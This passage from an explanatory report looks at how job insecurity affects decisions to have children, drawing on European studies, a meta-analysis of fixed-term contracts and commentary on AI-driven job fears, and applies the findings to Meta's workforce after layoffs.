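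The drop was about the same for men and women, unlike in Finland. One possible reason is that men who fear losing their jobs have reason to wait until they know more, while men who have already lost theirs no longer face that uncertainty. As in Austria and Finland, better-paid and better-educated workers reacted most.

The drop in births occurred among different groups in the three countries. In Austria it was among women without children. In Finland it was largest among women with one child, and in France it appeared only among people who were already parents. The French result would suggest that fear makes families smaller without making many people childless, but the Austrian result suggests the opposite, and a woman with no children can't safely rely on either.

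### Unemployment and temporary contracts

*Employment Instability and Fertility in Europe* (Alderotti, Vignoli and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of European studies whose data run from the early 1970s to 2015. It covered unemployment and fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date. People on fixed-term contracts have a job but can't count on keeping it, so their situation is closer to job insecurity than unemployment is.

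The table gives odds ratios. A figure below 1 means that people in the less secure position were less likely to have a child.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed, compared with employed | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Fixed-term contract, compared with permanent | 0.86 | 0.94 |

An odds ratio of 0.86 means that if 10 in 100 women with permanent jobs have a child in a given year, about 9 in 100 women on fixed-term contracts do. Unemployed women were slightly more likely to have a child than employed women. This seems to contradict the Austrian and Finnish results, but many women who lose a job soon find another, and then have a new career to protect. Some unemployed women may also have stopped work because they wanted a child.

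Alderotti and colleagues write that virtually none of the studies they combined used a rigorous method for separating cause from effect, which is the main weakness of the figures. People who want children soon may look for permanent jobs, in which case the contract is a result of their plans. The link was also weaker in studies that accounted for income or the partner's situation, so a secure partner probably offsets some of the risk.

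### AI and plans for children

Research on AI and births is still mostly theoretical. Adsera (2025), a population researcher at Princeton, writes that AI may extend or transform the effect of technological change on decisions about children. AI automates tasks and also changes who gets which work and how employers schedule it. More remote work could make it easier to combine a job with a baby, while automation could make jobs less secure, so births could rise or fall overall.

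Commentators are more pessimistic. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* argues that AI will probably lower birth rates, but concedes that "the jury is still out". The Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families*, an opinion piece in favour of a baby bonus, cites Deutsche Bank research in which 24% of workers under 35 were deeply concerned about losing their jobs to AI, compared with 10% of those over 55. Workers under 35 are also the group still deciding whether to have children. But the figures measure worry, and worried people may still have as many children as anyone else.

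Birth records can't yet show whether the AI agents of 2026 changed couples' plans to have children, because most couples who changed their plans would otherwise have had their child in 2027 or later.

Two other recent studies are about job security in general. FBK Magazine's *Stable employment encourages the decision to become a parent* (2026) describes research on Italian academics, in which a stable post strongly influenced both men's and women's decisions to become parents, and women spent longer in insecure jobs. Academics resemble Meta's engineers in their education, but an academic with a permanent post can stop worrying about losing it, and no job at Meta offers that security. In the University of Padua's *Few children?*, researchers showed people in four countries pairs of imaginary couples and asked which couple was more likely to have a child. Stable income and housing remained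 central to the answers, although people may choose differently for themselves than for an imaginary couple.

### What carries over to Meta

The Austrian, Finnish and French results suggest that high pay does not protect people from this effect. Educated, well-paid workers reacted most, probably because they had more of a career to lose. The United States also gives parents less support than those countries. In Austria a woman who lost her job could still receive parental leave benefits from the state, but an American who loses her job also loses the paid leave her employer provided.

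Other differences suggest a smaller effect at Meta. PsyPost's *New study reveals how male and female job loss disrupts family planning* notes that people with savings or higher earnings can usually cope better with losing a job. Some of Meta's engineers had job offers from rivals in the summer, which few Finns had in 1992. French workers with permanent contracts were used to strong job protection, so losing a little of it may have alarmed them more than it would alarm Americans, whose employers can usually dismiss them at any time.

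A partner's job also offers some protection. If both partners face a 10% yearly risk of losing their jobs and their employers' decisions are unrelated, the chance that at least one loses a job within 15 months is 23%, but the chance that both do is only 1.5%. Couples in which both partners work in technology have less protection, because their employers tend to cut jobs in the same years.

Meta could use its parental leave records for 2027 to check whether its staff are having fewer children. The Difference Engine put women at 35% of the workforce, which would be about 23,600 of the people who remain. If six in 100 of them normally have a child each year, that is about 1,400 births, and a 10% fall would mean 140 fewer. Chance usually moves a total of that size by about 40, so the fall would be visible in the records. The company could also compare birth rates in teams that lost a third of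 their people with those in teams that lost almost nobody.

Without such figures, it is unclear how many employees feel the same as the one who spoke in August. Her account, if true, shows that fear of a layoff can affect a decision about children. The Austrian results suggest that most of her colleagues would not act as she did, since even women who lost their jobs went on to have at least 90% of the births that would otherwise have been expected.
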